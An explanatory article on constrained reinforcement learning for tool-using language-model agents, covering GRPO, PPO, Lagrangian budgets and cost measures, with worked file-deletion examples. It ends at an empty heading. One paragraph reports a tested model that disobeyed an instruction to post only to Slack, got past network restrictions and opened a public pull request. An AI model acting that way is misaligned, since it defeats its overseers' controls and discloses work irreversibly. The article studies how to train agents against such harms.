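# Constrained reinforcement learning for tool-using language-model agents

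## How tool-using agents are trained with reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system to do a task as well as it can while keeping some measure of harm under a stated limit. Much of the research concerns robots and vehicles, but researchers have begun to apply the idea to language models, which now send emails, edit files and move money on a user's behalf. The problem is formally called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the goal is to maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost, the measure of harm, within a budget. Every method for solving it modifies ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

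### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools such as a search engine, a command line or an email client. To use a tool, the model writes a command, known as a tool call, in a fixed format. Software outside the model then runs the tool and appends the result to the model's input for the next step.

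*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of this loop. The model reasons in text and, when it lacks a fact, writes a search query between two markers. The software sends the query to a search engine and inserts the returned passages into the text, and the model continues from there. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or reaches its limit on actions. The full record of an attempt, containing the model's text, tool calls and tool outputs in order, is called a trajectory (or rollout).

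*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a tool-using agent as acting in an environment that has its own state. Each tool call moves the environment to a new state and returns an observation, and the agent sees only the observation. For example, an instruction to tidy a folder doesn't say whose files are in it, and the agent finds out, if at all, from a listing several steps into the task. Evidence about what the agent is allowed to do can therefore appear halfway through the trajectory, after the point at which a chatbot would have decided whether to answer or refuse.

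*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary chat training as a single-step decision problem in which the model receives a prompt, emits one response, and the episode ends. A bad reply can still do harm, but someone must first read it and choose to act on it. Tool calls that only fetch information are almost as harmless. Other calls change the environment directly by deleting data, making a payment or sending a message, and an apology later in the same trajectory does not undo the change.

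OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident from the company's own testing of a model built to work alone for long periods. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark where participants compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the benchmark's rules instead, which ask for a pull request (a public proposal to change shared code) on GitHub. To do this, it got past restrictions that should have kept it off the outside network. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it and six successive record submissions cite it, so the disclosure can't be undone. A scorer looking only at the benchmark would have counted the run as a good one.

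### The policy and its update

The policy is the model viewed as a rule for choosing what to write next. A model with weights $\theta$ writes the token $y_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$, where the history $h_t$ contains the instruction, everything the model has written and every tool reply so far. The environment executes a command only once it is complete, so *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches the reward for each command to its last token.

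A reward is a number that scores what happened at a step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, often with later rewards discounted by a factor slightly below 1. Trainers can also give each trajectory a single score at the end instead of scoring each step. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, where they train tool-calling models against users and tools simulated by another language model. They don't use a discount, so the return equals the final score. This score, the task reward $R$, measures how well the trajectory did what the user asked.

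Training has to find weights that make the expected value of $R$ high. Nobody can differentiate a search engine or a file system with respect to the model's weights, but the policy gradient needs only the derivatives of the model's own probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t \in M(\tau)} A(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

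Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected task reward, $\tau$ is a trajectory sampled from the policy, and $M(\tau)$ is the set of tokens in it that the model wrote. The gradient of a token's log-probability gives the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The advantage $A(\tau)$ multiplies this gradient. Its sign determines whether the update makes the trajectory's tokens more or less likely, and its magnitude scales the update.

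The simplest advantage is $A = R - b$, where the baseline $b$ is an estimate of what the policy usually scores on this prompt. If $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then without a baseline, failures contribute nothing and the update can only push successes up. With $b = 0.5$, successes get $+0.5$ and failures get $-0.5$, so both affect the update. Subtracting $b$ reduces noise without adding bias, provided that $b$ does not depend on the tokens the model goes on to choose. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ under the policy is zero, and it remains zero when multiplied by $b$.

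The formula also multiplies every token in the trajectory by the same number, which is a serious weakness for safety. If an agent takes forty sensible steps and one reckless one and then succeeds, the update reinforces all forty-one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the problem of working out which tool call in a long sequence deserves the credit or blame is largely unsolved.

### Tool replies receive no gradient

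The restriction to $M(\tau)$ is easy to overlook in an implementation, because a trajectory is one long string and standard code computes the loss over all of it, including search results. Applying the advantage to those tokens trains the model to produce (or avoid producing) text that a search engine wrote. Implementations usually prevent this with a mask that sets the loss on tool tokens to zero. The tool outputs still influence training, because everything the model writes afterwards depends on them.

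Jin and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model's average share of exactly correct answers across seven question-answering datasets was 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without it. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaces the search engine with a language model that imitates one, reports a smaller effect for a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 36.07 out of 100 with masking and 34.53 without it. Both experiments use agents whose only tool is search, so they provide evidence about learning to use tools but not about unsafe actions.

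### PPO and GRPO

Generating trajectories is slow, particularly when tools have to run, so trainers like to take several update steps from each batch. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that produced the batch. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that did the sampling, and it limits how much any token can gain from moving that ratio. For each token it maximises

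$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability is 20% above the old value if its advantage is positive, or 20% below if its advantage is negative.

PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the return from the history so far. The advantage compares the trajectory's return with the critic's prediction, so it can change from token to token as the prediction does. Zhang and colleagues note that the critic is typically as large as the policy, which adds substantially to the number of parameters being trained.

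*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It keeps PPO's clipping and drops the critic. For each prompt the policy generates a group of $G$ trajectories, and each trajectory's score counts only in comparison with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's average score and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of its scores. When there is one score per trajectory, every token the model wrote in trajectory $i$ receives the same $\hat{A}_i$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt than PPO because it computes its baseline from the group. If all the scores in a group are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, even when every attempt was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable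 Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports this about its own training. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight a safety penalty carries.

The comparison in *Search-R1* does not settle whether PPO or GRPO works better on agents. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster, because PPO's critic needs some steps to warm up, but that GRPO's reward collapsed after long training while PPO's stayed stable. They recommend PPO for their setting, but GRPO has the higher average final score in three of the four model configurations, by about 0.01 each time. PPO is well ahead in the fourth (0.431 against 0.350).

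### The KL penalty

Training on reward alone can make a model's text very different from what it produced before. To limit this change, trainers commonly subtract $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the objective, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. This differs from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is only a few updates behind the current policy $\pi_\theta$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over text that the current policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the current policy favours text that is improbable under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

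*DeepSeekMath* adds the penalty directly to the loss, which keeps it out of the advantage calculation. The penalty is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, omits it.

The KL penalty does not work as a safety limit because it penalizes any departure from the reference model, including a departure towards asking for permission first. If the reference model already deletes things too freely, continuing to do so incurs no penalty.

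### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made PPO standard for chat models, the reward comes from another model. People see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one. A reward model $r_\phi$ then learns to give higher scores to the responses people picked, usually by fitting

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

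where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Once fitted, $r_\phi$ can score responses that no person has read. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing in the fit.

The reward can instead come from a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training small agents, distinguishes this kind of training from preference tuning, which uses a learned judge. Jin and colleagues used exact match to train their search agent. They avoided a neural reward model partly because of its cost and partly because large-scale training is sensitive to the particular form of the reward.

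Scoring programs are not always available for agent tasks, and they also make mistakes. Tang and colleagues use an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge whole trajectories, and they tested it against a rule-based scorer on 410 tool-calling examples. The judge agreed with the rules 87% of the time and had a precision of 0.72, so more than a quarter of the examples it accepted were wrong according to the rules. When they checked by hand 20 model-written trajectories that the rules had marked wrong, half were correct. Errors like these affect any agent trained on a score, whether the score measures success or safety.

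### Eight attempts at one clean-up task

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space in a shared folder. The agent is allowed to delete temporary files but needs the owner's permission to delete any other file. The trainer samples eight trajectories for this prompt and gives each one a task reward and a cost. The reward is $R = 1$ if the agent freed enough space, and the cost is $C = 1$ if it deleted any other file without permission.

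| Trajectory | What the agent did | $R$ | $C$ | GRPO advantage from $R$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted temporary files only; freed enough space | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | Asked an owner, got permission, freed enough space | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | Deleted a colleague's dataset unasked; freed enough space | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | Deleted old backups unasked; freed enough space | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | Listed the files and ran out of steps | 0 | 0 | −1 |
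| 6 | Looked in the wrong folder and changed nothing | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | Deleted too few temporary files | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | Declined the task | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The mean of $R$ is 0.5 and the mean of $C$ is 0.25. Because $C$ is either 0 or 1 for a whole trajectory, 0.25 is also the violation rate, the share of trajectories with at least one unsafe action. Every $R$ lies exactly 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages come out at $+1$ and $-1$. (Code that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance gives about $\pm 0.94$.)

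With the task reward alone, the update reinforces trajectories 3 and 4 exactly as strongly as 1 and 2. This makes the unauthorised deletions more likely, along with the sensible steps around them. The update also discourages trajectory 8, in which the agent did nothing, as strongly as it does the other failures.

Keeping $C$ as a separate number at least records the problem, and Yang and colleagues also use separate indicators for task completion and forbidden side effects in their evaluation. But the record doesn't determine how the update should treat trajectories 3 and 4, the two unsafe successes. They provide half of the group's evidence about how to finish the task. If the update penalizes them heavily enough, they rank below trajectories 5 to 8, and the agent learns to prefer failure to an unsafe success. That may be right when the data at risk is a colleague's only copy of a dataset,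 but excessive when it is a backup that nobody wanted.

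## Safety as a limit on expected cost

A designer may not know how many successful clean-ups would make up for one deleted dataset, but may still know how often deletions are tolerable, for example in at most 2% of runs. A constrained Markov decision process takes that limit as an input.

### The definition

An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The constrained version, for which the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, adds one or more cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and a budget $d_j$ for each. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, follow Altman and pose the problem in this form:

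$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_j(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d_j \;\text{ for every } j$$

With a single cost, the problem is to maximise the expected return $J_R(\pi)$ while keeping the expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ at or below a limit $d$. If the 0-or-1 cost of the clean-up task is not discounted, $J_C$ is the violation rate, and $d = 0.02$ allows violations in 2% of runs.

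Both expectations average over the prompts, the model's sampling and the tools' outputs. The budget therefore does not limit how bad a single run can be. Limiting that requires a stricter kind of constraint.

### States and actions for an agent that sees only its history

Chen and colleagues treat language as a token-level process in which the state is the sequence of tokens so far and each action appends the next token. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) uses the same actions, includes retrieved documents and dialogue history in the state, and sets a separate threshold for each of several costs. Tools complicate this slightly, because a token that completes a command also adds the tool's reply, which the model can't fully predict.

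Working at the level of turns is often more natural. One action is then a whole message or tool call, and the next state is the history plus the reply. Token-level and turn-level totals for reward and cost are the same without a discount but can differ greatly with one. At $\gamma = 0.99$ per token, a harmful call 500 tokens into the trajectory counts for 0.7% of its nominal cost, so it would barely count against a budget on discounted cost. At $\gamma = 0.99$ per turn, a harmful call ten turns in still counts for 90%.

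Treating the history as the state also works when the agent can't see some facts, such as who owns a file, because the history and the action together determine the probability of each possible reply and the expected cost of the action. Suppose three in ten of the old archives in a shared folder belong to someone else, and nothing in the history shows which. Deleting one has an expected cost of 0.3, even though a scorer with access to the ownership records will assign a cost of either 0 or 1. If the agent lists the owners first, the expected cost becomes 0 or 1, depending on the listing. A tight budget therefore favours policies that check ownership before deleting. If no available tool reveals the owner, the agent can only leave the archive alone or accept an expected cost of 0.3.

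### The Lagrangian and the price of the budget

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Take a fixed policy and choose the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, the best choice is $\lambda = 0$, and $L$ equals $J_R$. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and a larger and larger $\lambda$ pushes $L$ towards minus infinity. Maximising over policies after this step can never select one that breaks the budget, so the constrained problem is the same as

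$$\max_\pi\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, L(\pi, \lambda)$$

This form is not yet very useful for training, because the multiplier is chosen after the policy. Swapping the order gives the dual problem, $\min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda)$, where $D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda)$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so computing $D(\lambda)$ is ordinary reinforcement learning on the score $R - \lambda C$. The outer problem has only one unknown, and its slope is easy to estimate. As $\lambda$ rises, $L$ falls when measured cost is over budget and rises when it is under, so the dual update raises $\lambda$ in the first case and lowers it in the second.

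Any policy within budget has $L \ge J_R$, so $D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the best reward achievable within the budget. The smallest value of $D$ is the tightest such bound. The difference between this value and the best achievable reward is the duality gap, which is zero under strong duality.

When strong duality holds, the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ is also a price. Let $V(d)$ be the best expected reward at budget $d$. Then

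$$V(d) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big[\max_\pi \big(J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)\big) + \lambda d\Big]$$

For each $\lambda$, the expression in brackets is a straight line in $d$ with slope $\lambda$, and $V$ is the value of the lowest line at each $d$. At the current budget the lowest line has slope $\lambda^*$, so increasing the budget by a small amount $\Delta$ raises the best reward by about $\lambda^* \Delta$. If the policy with the highest reward already has an expected cost below the budget, increasing the budget doesn't change the best reward, and $\lambda^* = 0$.

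### A risky strategy and a careful one

Suppose an agent has two ways to do a task. The risky strategy succeeds 90% of the time and commits a violation 10% of the time. The careful strategy succeeds 70% of the time and never commits a violation. The agent's violation rate must not exceed 2%.

If the agent uses the risky strategy with probability $p$, then $J_R = 0.7 + 0.2p$ and $J_C = 0.1p$. Success rises with $p$, so the best policy takes $p$ as high as the budget allows, which is 0.2. This policy succeeds 74% of the time. The Lagrangian is

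$$L(p, \lambda) = 0.7 + 0.02\lambda + p\,(0.2 - 0.1\lambda)$$

The coefficient of $p$ is positive when $\lambda < 2$, so the maximum is at $p = 1$, and negative when $\lambda > 2$, so the maximum is at $p = 0$. So $D(\lambda)$ is $0.9 - 0.08\lambda$ up to $\lambda = 2$ and $0.7 + 0.02\lambda$ after that. Its lowest value is 0.74, at $\lambda = 2$, which equals the constrained optimum, so there is no duality gap. This value of $\lambda$ is also the rate at which success rises with the violation budget. Allowing one more percentage point of violations raises success by two percentage points, until the budget reaches 10% and the agent can use the risky strategy every time.

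| Fixed $\lambda$ | Score of risky strategy | Score of careful strategy | Best policy for that score | Success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Always risky | 90% | 10% |
| 1.9 | 0.71 | 0.70 | Always risky | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Any mix | 70–90% | 0–10% |
| 2.1 | 0.69 | 0.70 | Always careful | 70% | 0% |

No fixed penalty in the table is enough to determine the right policy. At 1.9 the agent violates at five times the permitted rate, and at 2.1 it uses none of the budget. Even at exactly 2, the correct penalty, the 20% mix has the same score as infinitely many other policies, most of which exceed the budget. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) calls the belief that the right penalty multiplier is enough the "scalarization fallacy" and compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves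 equally often, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only an even mix can't be exploited if the opponent adapts. The multiplier plays the role of the opponent in the constrained problem. Letting it adapt during training avoids the problem with a fixed penalty but can make the multiplier oscillate around 2.

### When strong duality holds

Neither $J_R$ nor $J_C$ is a concave function of the policy in general, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, and non-concave problems often have a duality gap. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids this gap by a change of variables from the policy to its occupancy measure, which is how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the occupancy measure. Szepesvári shows that, for finitely many states and actions, the occupancy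 measures of all policies form a set described by linear equations, and that each point in the set is the occupancy measure of some policy that depends only on the current state. The constrained problem is therefore a linear program, and a linear program that has a solution has no duality gap.

An agent can choose between any two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each run. Its expected reward and cost then lie on the line segment between those of the two policies, so the achievable pairs of expected reward and cost form a convex set. Strong duality needs only this convexity and a technical condition, usually Slater's condition, which requires some policy to be strictly under the budget. The careful strategy satisfies it because it has no violations.

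This argument depends on randomisation. If the agent in the example had to always use one strategy, the best it could do within budget would be 70%. The dual value would still be 74%, leaving a gap of four percentage points. Szepesvári also notes that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Yet he concedes that randomised behaviour is hard to defend in practice, because it makes a system less accountable and harder to explain. Little randomisation is needed, however. He cites a result in Altman's book that with $n$ constraints some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states.

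Language models already randomise because they sample their tokens, but operators can switch sampling off. If an operator always takes the most probable token, a policy that begins a risky plan 60% of the time will always begin it, raising its violation rate in the example from 6% to 10%, while a policy that begins one 20% of the time will never do so. A policy that meets its budget with sampling during training may therefore exceed it when deployed without sampling.

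Neural networks weaken the guarantee in two ways. The first is that a network with a fixed architecture can't represent every policy. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour, so the pairs of reward and cost that the network can achieve may not form a convex set. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for a general class of policies and approximately zero for sufficiently rich parametrisations. This suggests that the gap is small for a model with billions of weights, but no one can check its size for a particular model.

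The other, more serious weakness is that $D(\lambda)$ is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, while gradient training finds a policy that is only good compared with nearby ones. If training gets stuck, the Lagrangian value it reaches is below $D(\lambda)$ and no longer gives a bound, and the multiplier is updated using the costs of a policy that isn't optimal for it. The 2019 paper states that its theory does not imply that the problem can always be solved. In the clean-up task, if the policy has never sampled asking an owner for permission, adjusting the multiplier can only trade deletions against failures, and the multiplier will settle at a value that reflects the missing option.

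### What a KL penalty changes

The two-strategy example is problematic mostly because the objective is linear in $p$, which makes the best policy jump from one extreme to the other. Adding the KL penalty towards a reference model makes the objective curved.

Suppose the reference model uses the two strategies equally often and the penalty has strength $\beta = 0.05$. The objective now includes $-\beta\,[\,p \ln 2p + (1-p)\ln 2(1-p)\,]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

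$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \exp\!\left(\frac{0.2 - 0.1\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

To meet the budget exactly, $p$ must be 0.2, which makes the left side 0.25. Solving for the multiplier then gives $\lambda = 2 + 0.5 \ln 4 \approx 2.69$.

| $\lambda$ | Use of risky strategy | Success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 89.6% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| 2.5 | 27% | 75.4% | 2.7% |
| 2.69 | 20% | 74.0% | 2.0% |
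| 3 | 12% | 72.4% | 1.2% |

Each $\lambda$ now has exactly one best policy, and errors in $\lambda$ have moderate effects. A $\lambda$ 10% below 2.69 gives a violation rate of about 3%. The value 2.69 is higher than 2 because a looser budget now lets the agent both succeed more often and stay closer to the reference model, which is riskier than the budget permits.

The policy's sensitivity to $\lambda$ depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.005$, the required multiplier is about 2.07, and raising $\lambda$ by roughly 0.2 can change the policy from 90% risky to 10% risky. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the change again becomes a jump at $\lambda = 2$. If the budget is zero, no finite $\lambda$ can satisfy it, because the formula always gives the risky strategy some positive probability and some violations remain.

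Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the general version for single responses. Given a prompt $x$, a reward model $r$, a cost model $c$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy for a fixed $\lambda$ is

$$\pi^*_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

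The formula scales the reference model's probability for each response up or down according to the net score. The dual function also has a closed form, with first derivative $d - \mathbb{E}[c]$ and second derivative equal to the average variance of the cost under $\pi^*_\lambda$, divided by $\beta$. A variance can't be negative, so expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises. Binary search can therefore find the right multiplier by trying a value, estimating the expected cost, and moving up or down. Chittepu and colleagues do this on a small set of prompts, using several samples from the reference model for each. They then use $r - \lambda c$ to choose among sampled responses, without changing the model's weights. They warn that the calibration may suffer if deployment prompts differ from those in the calibration set.

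The formula needs a correction before it applies to an agent. A trajectory contains tool replies, which the policy doesn't choose. Reweighting whole trajectories by their net score would also raise the probability of runs in which the tools happened to return something convenient, as if the policy could pick its luck. The correct version reweights one action at a time:

$$\pi^*_\lambda(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_\lambda(h,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

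Here $Q_\lambda(h,a)$ is the expected net reward from taking action $a$ after history $h$ and acting optimally from then on, minus later KL penalties. Because $Q_\lambda$ is an expectation, the two-strategy calculation uses each strategy's average score rather than the score of an individual run. Estimating $Q_\lambda$ over a long task is hard. Even for single responses, Chittepu and colleagues call the token-by-token use of their method a heuristic, since the exact calculation would have to sum over every possible continuation.

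### Whether a reward could do the same job

According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. If this is right, a safety budget is at most a convenience, because a well-chosen reward would have the same effect.

Szepesvári argues against it on the grounds that an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, while the constrained problem can have an optimum that must randomise, as the 20% mix does. So no reward on the same states and actions can make that mix the only optimal policy. A second difference matters more for agents. In an ordinary process, the best action in one state doesn't depend on how often episodes begin somewhere else, but under an average budget it does. If half of users' requests involve no risk and the other half look like the two-strategy task,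 the 2% budget permits the risky strategy in 40% of the risky requests instead of 20%, even though those requests are unchanged. A reward attached to each trajectory can't depend on what other users ask for.

Other limits on rewards do not involve budgets. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some tasks and environments, no reward based on the current state and action singles out the desired behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that several rewards together can single out any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. These results have less force for a language-model agent. One of the standard counterexamples requires opposite actions in two states, so the right action in one depends on what the agent does in the other. When the state is the entire history, a reward can depend on both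 actions. Szepesvári's argument still applies, because even a reward that depends on the whole trajectory is averaged over trajectories.

The best way to defend the reward side is to accept the mathematics and question the goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that a preference over possible histories can be expressed as a reward exactly when it satisfies five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected-utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences behave over time. They also show that constrained objectives can violate two of the classical axioms, independence and continuity.

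The two-strategy example violates both independence and continuity. Under the 2% budget, the careful strategy is better than the risky one because the risky one exceeds the limit. Independence requires this ranking to stay the same when both strategies are mixed in the same way with a third option. But if a random draw assigns 80% of runs to the careful strategy regardless, the risky strategy becomes the better choice for the remaining 20%, since the resulting mix is exactly on budget and succeeds more often. Continuity fails because this mix is better than the careful strategy alone, which is better than the risky strategy alone, yet no blend of the mix and the risky strategy is exactly as good as the careful strategy. Adding any more of the risky strategy to the mix breaks the budget.

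This can look like a defect in the budget. Once the draw has come up "risky" for a particular run, that run has a 10% chance of a violation, and by the budget's own standard the agent should switch to the careful strategy. Deleting a dataset does the same harm whichever strategy was drawn. A designer who thinks one violation cancels out more than two successes should want the careful strategy every time, and one who thinks it cancels out fewer should always want the risky strategy. At exactly two, the designer has no reason to prefer or object to the 20% mix. On this view, the 2% figure conceals an exchange rate between violations and successes that the designer ought to state openly.

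One reply is that designers often have a limit but no exchange rate. A review team might be able to investigate only two incidents per hundred runs, in which case the harm of an incident depends on how many others there are. A defender of rewards can answer that designers should then score the whole deployment instead of the single run. That restores the axioms but leaves the trainer without a score for any one trajectory, which the policy update needs. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) leaves open whether objectives that violate the axioms are reasonable. As an account of what the designer should want, the argument for rewards seems better for separate, irreversible harms, such as destroying one person's only copy of a file, and the argument for constraints seems better for limits on a shared resource.

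In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Szepesvári concludes that methods built for a single reward remain useful, provided that something keeps readjusting the weights that combine the rewards. With a KL penalty, a fixed weight of 2.69 makes the 20% mix the unique optimum, although the KL term depends on the policy's own probabilities and so isn't a reward in Sutton's sense. The budget provides a way to find that weight. A trainer couldn't work it out from the value of a deleted file, because it depends on $\beta$, on the reference model and on how well each strategy works. It also changes during training. If the careful strategy improves from 70% success to 80%, the weight that meets the same budget falls to about 1.69. A trainer who kept it at 2.69 would get a violation rate of 0.3% and a success rate of 80.3%, when the budget allowed 82% success.

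## Measuring unsafe behaviour as a cost

A budget limits only the quantity that the trainer has chosen as the cost. In the clean-up task, each run had a cost of 0 or 1, so the budget limited the violation rate. Other definitions of cost would also suit this task, but the same budget would then permit different behaviour.

### Indicators, counts and severities

Suppose three agents each do 1,000 clean-up runs and sometimes delete files without permission. Agent A deletes one unimportant log file in each of 20 runs, Agent B deletes ten old backups in each of 2 runs, and Agent C deletes one irreplaceable dataset in each of 5 runs. A reviewer grades each run by its worst deletion, with 1 for a log file, 2 for a backup and 5 for a dataset.

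| Agent | Share of runs with a violation | Violations per run | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

With a budget of 0.01, agent A fails on every measure, B fails only if the cost is measured as a count, and C fails only if it is measured by severity.

An indicator cost is 1 when a stated event happens and 0 otherwise. Its average is the frequency of the event, which makes a budget easy to choose. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) recommend indicators for this reason in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, in work on training video-game characters. They point out that with an arbitrary cost, designers may have to train an unconstrained agent first to learn what range of budgets is sensible.

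Their indicators apply to single time steps, so the budget limits the share of steps on which an event occurs, such as standing in lava at most 1% of the time. For an agent, this limit is much weaker than it sounds. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being a violation, 33% of 40-action runs contain at least one. An agent could also lower its share of violations by adding harmless calls. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, instead use one indicator per trajectory and estimate the violation rate by averaging over the batch. They tested this in a gridworld, in simulated driving and on mathematical reasoning.

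A trajectory indicator does not increase after the first violation, so once an agent has deleted one dataset, deleting the rest adds no cost. Counting violations fixes this. It is also stricter, because a run with a violation has a count of at least 1, so keeping the average count below 0.02 keeps the violation rate below 2%. But a count depends on how the trainer divides up the harm. A single command that erases a folder of 200 files could count as 1 violation or as 200.

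Averaging severity grades as a cost assumes that the ratios between them are meaningful. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) had models grade the impact of an agent's behaviour from 0 (no identified harm) to 5 (severe). Averaging these grades treats five runs with negligible impact as being as bad as one with severe impact. A designer who has a limit but doesn't know how to weigh one harm against another would have to make up the weights. Wang and Gao avoid this problem by basing their verdicts on a separate risk score from 1 to 5 and counting 3 or higher as unsafe, which reduces the score to a binary indicator. The choice of 3 still affects the average, because their rubric also gives a 3 to cases where the evidence is "genuinely conflicted", and these therefore count as unsafe.

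Driving and robotics benchmarks usually add up costs over an episode. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, use an average budget of 25 per episode, which an agent can meet by incurring 25 every time or by incurring 100 in a quarter of episodes and zero in the rest. They also report how often the cost exceeds 25 and how often it exceeds 100. In their hardest driving setting, a standard Lagrangian method exceeded 25 in 39.2% of episodes and 100 in 31.6%, so most of the episodes over budget exceeded it more than fourfold. On a racing track, they found that lower cost largely reflected less distance travelled, and no policy finished a stage. Similarly, a tool-using agent can get a cost of zero by declining every task.

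The trainer must also decide whether an attempted unsafe action counts towards the cost. Yang and colleagues count a forbidden side effect if the agent proposes or executes it. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only executed actions. If a permission system blocks every unauthorised deletion, a cost based on executed deletions is always zero, so training does not discourage the agent from attempting them.

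### Program checks and model judges

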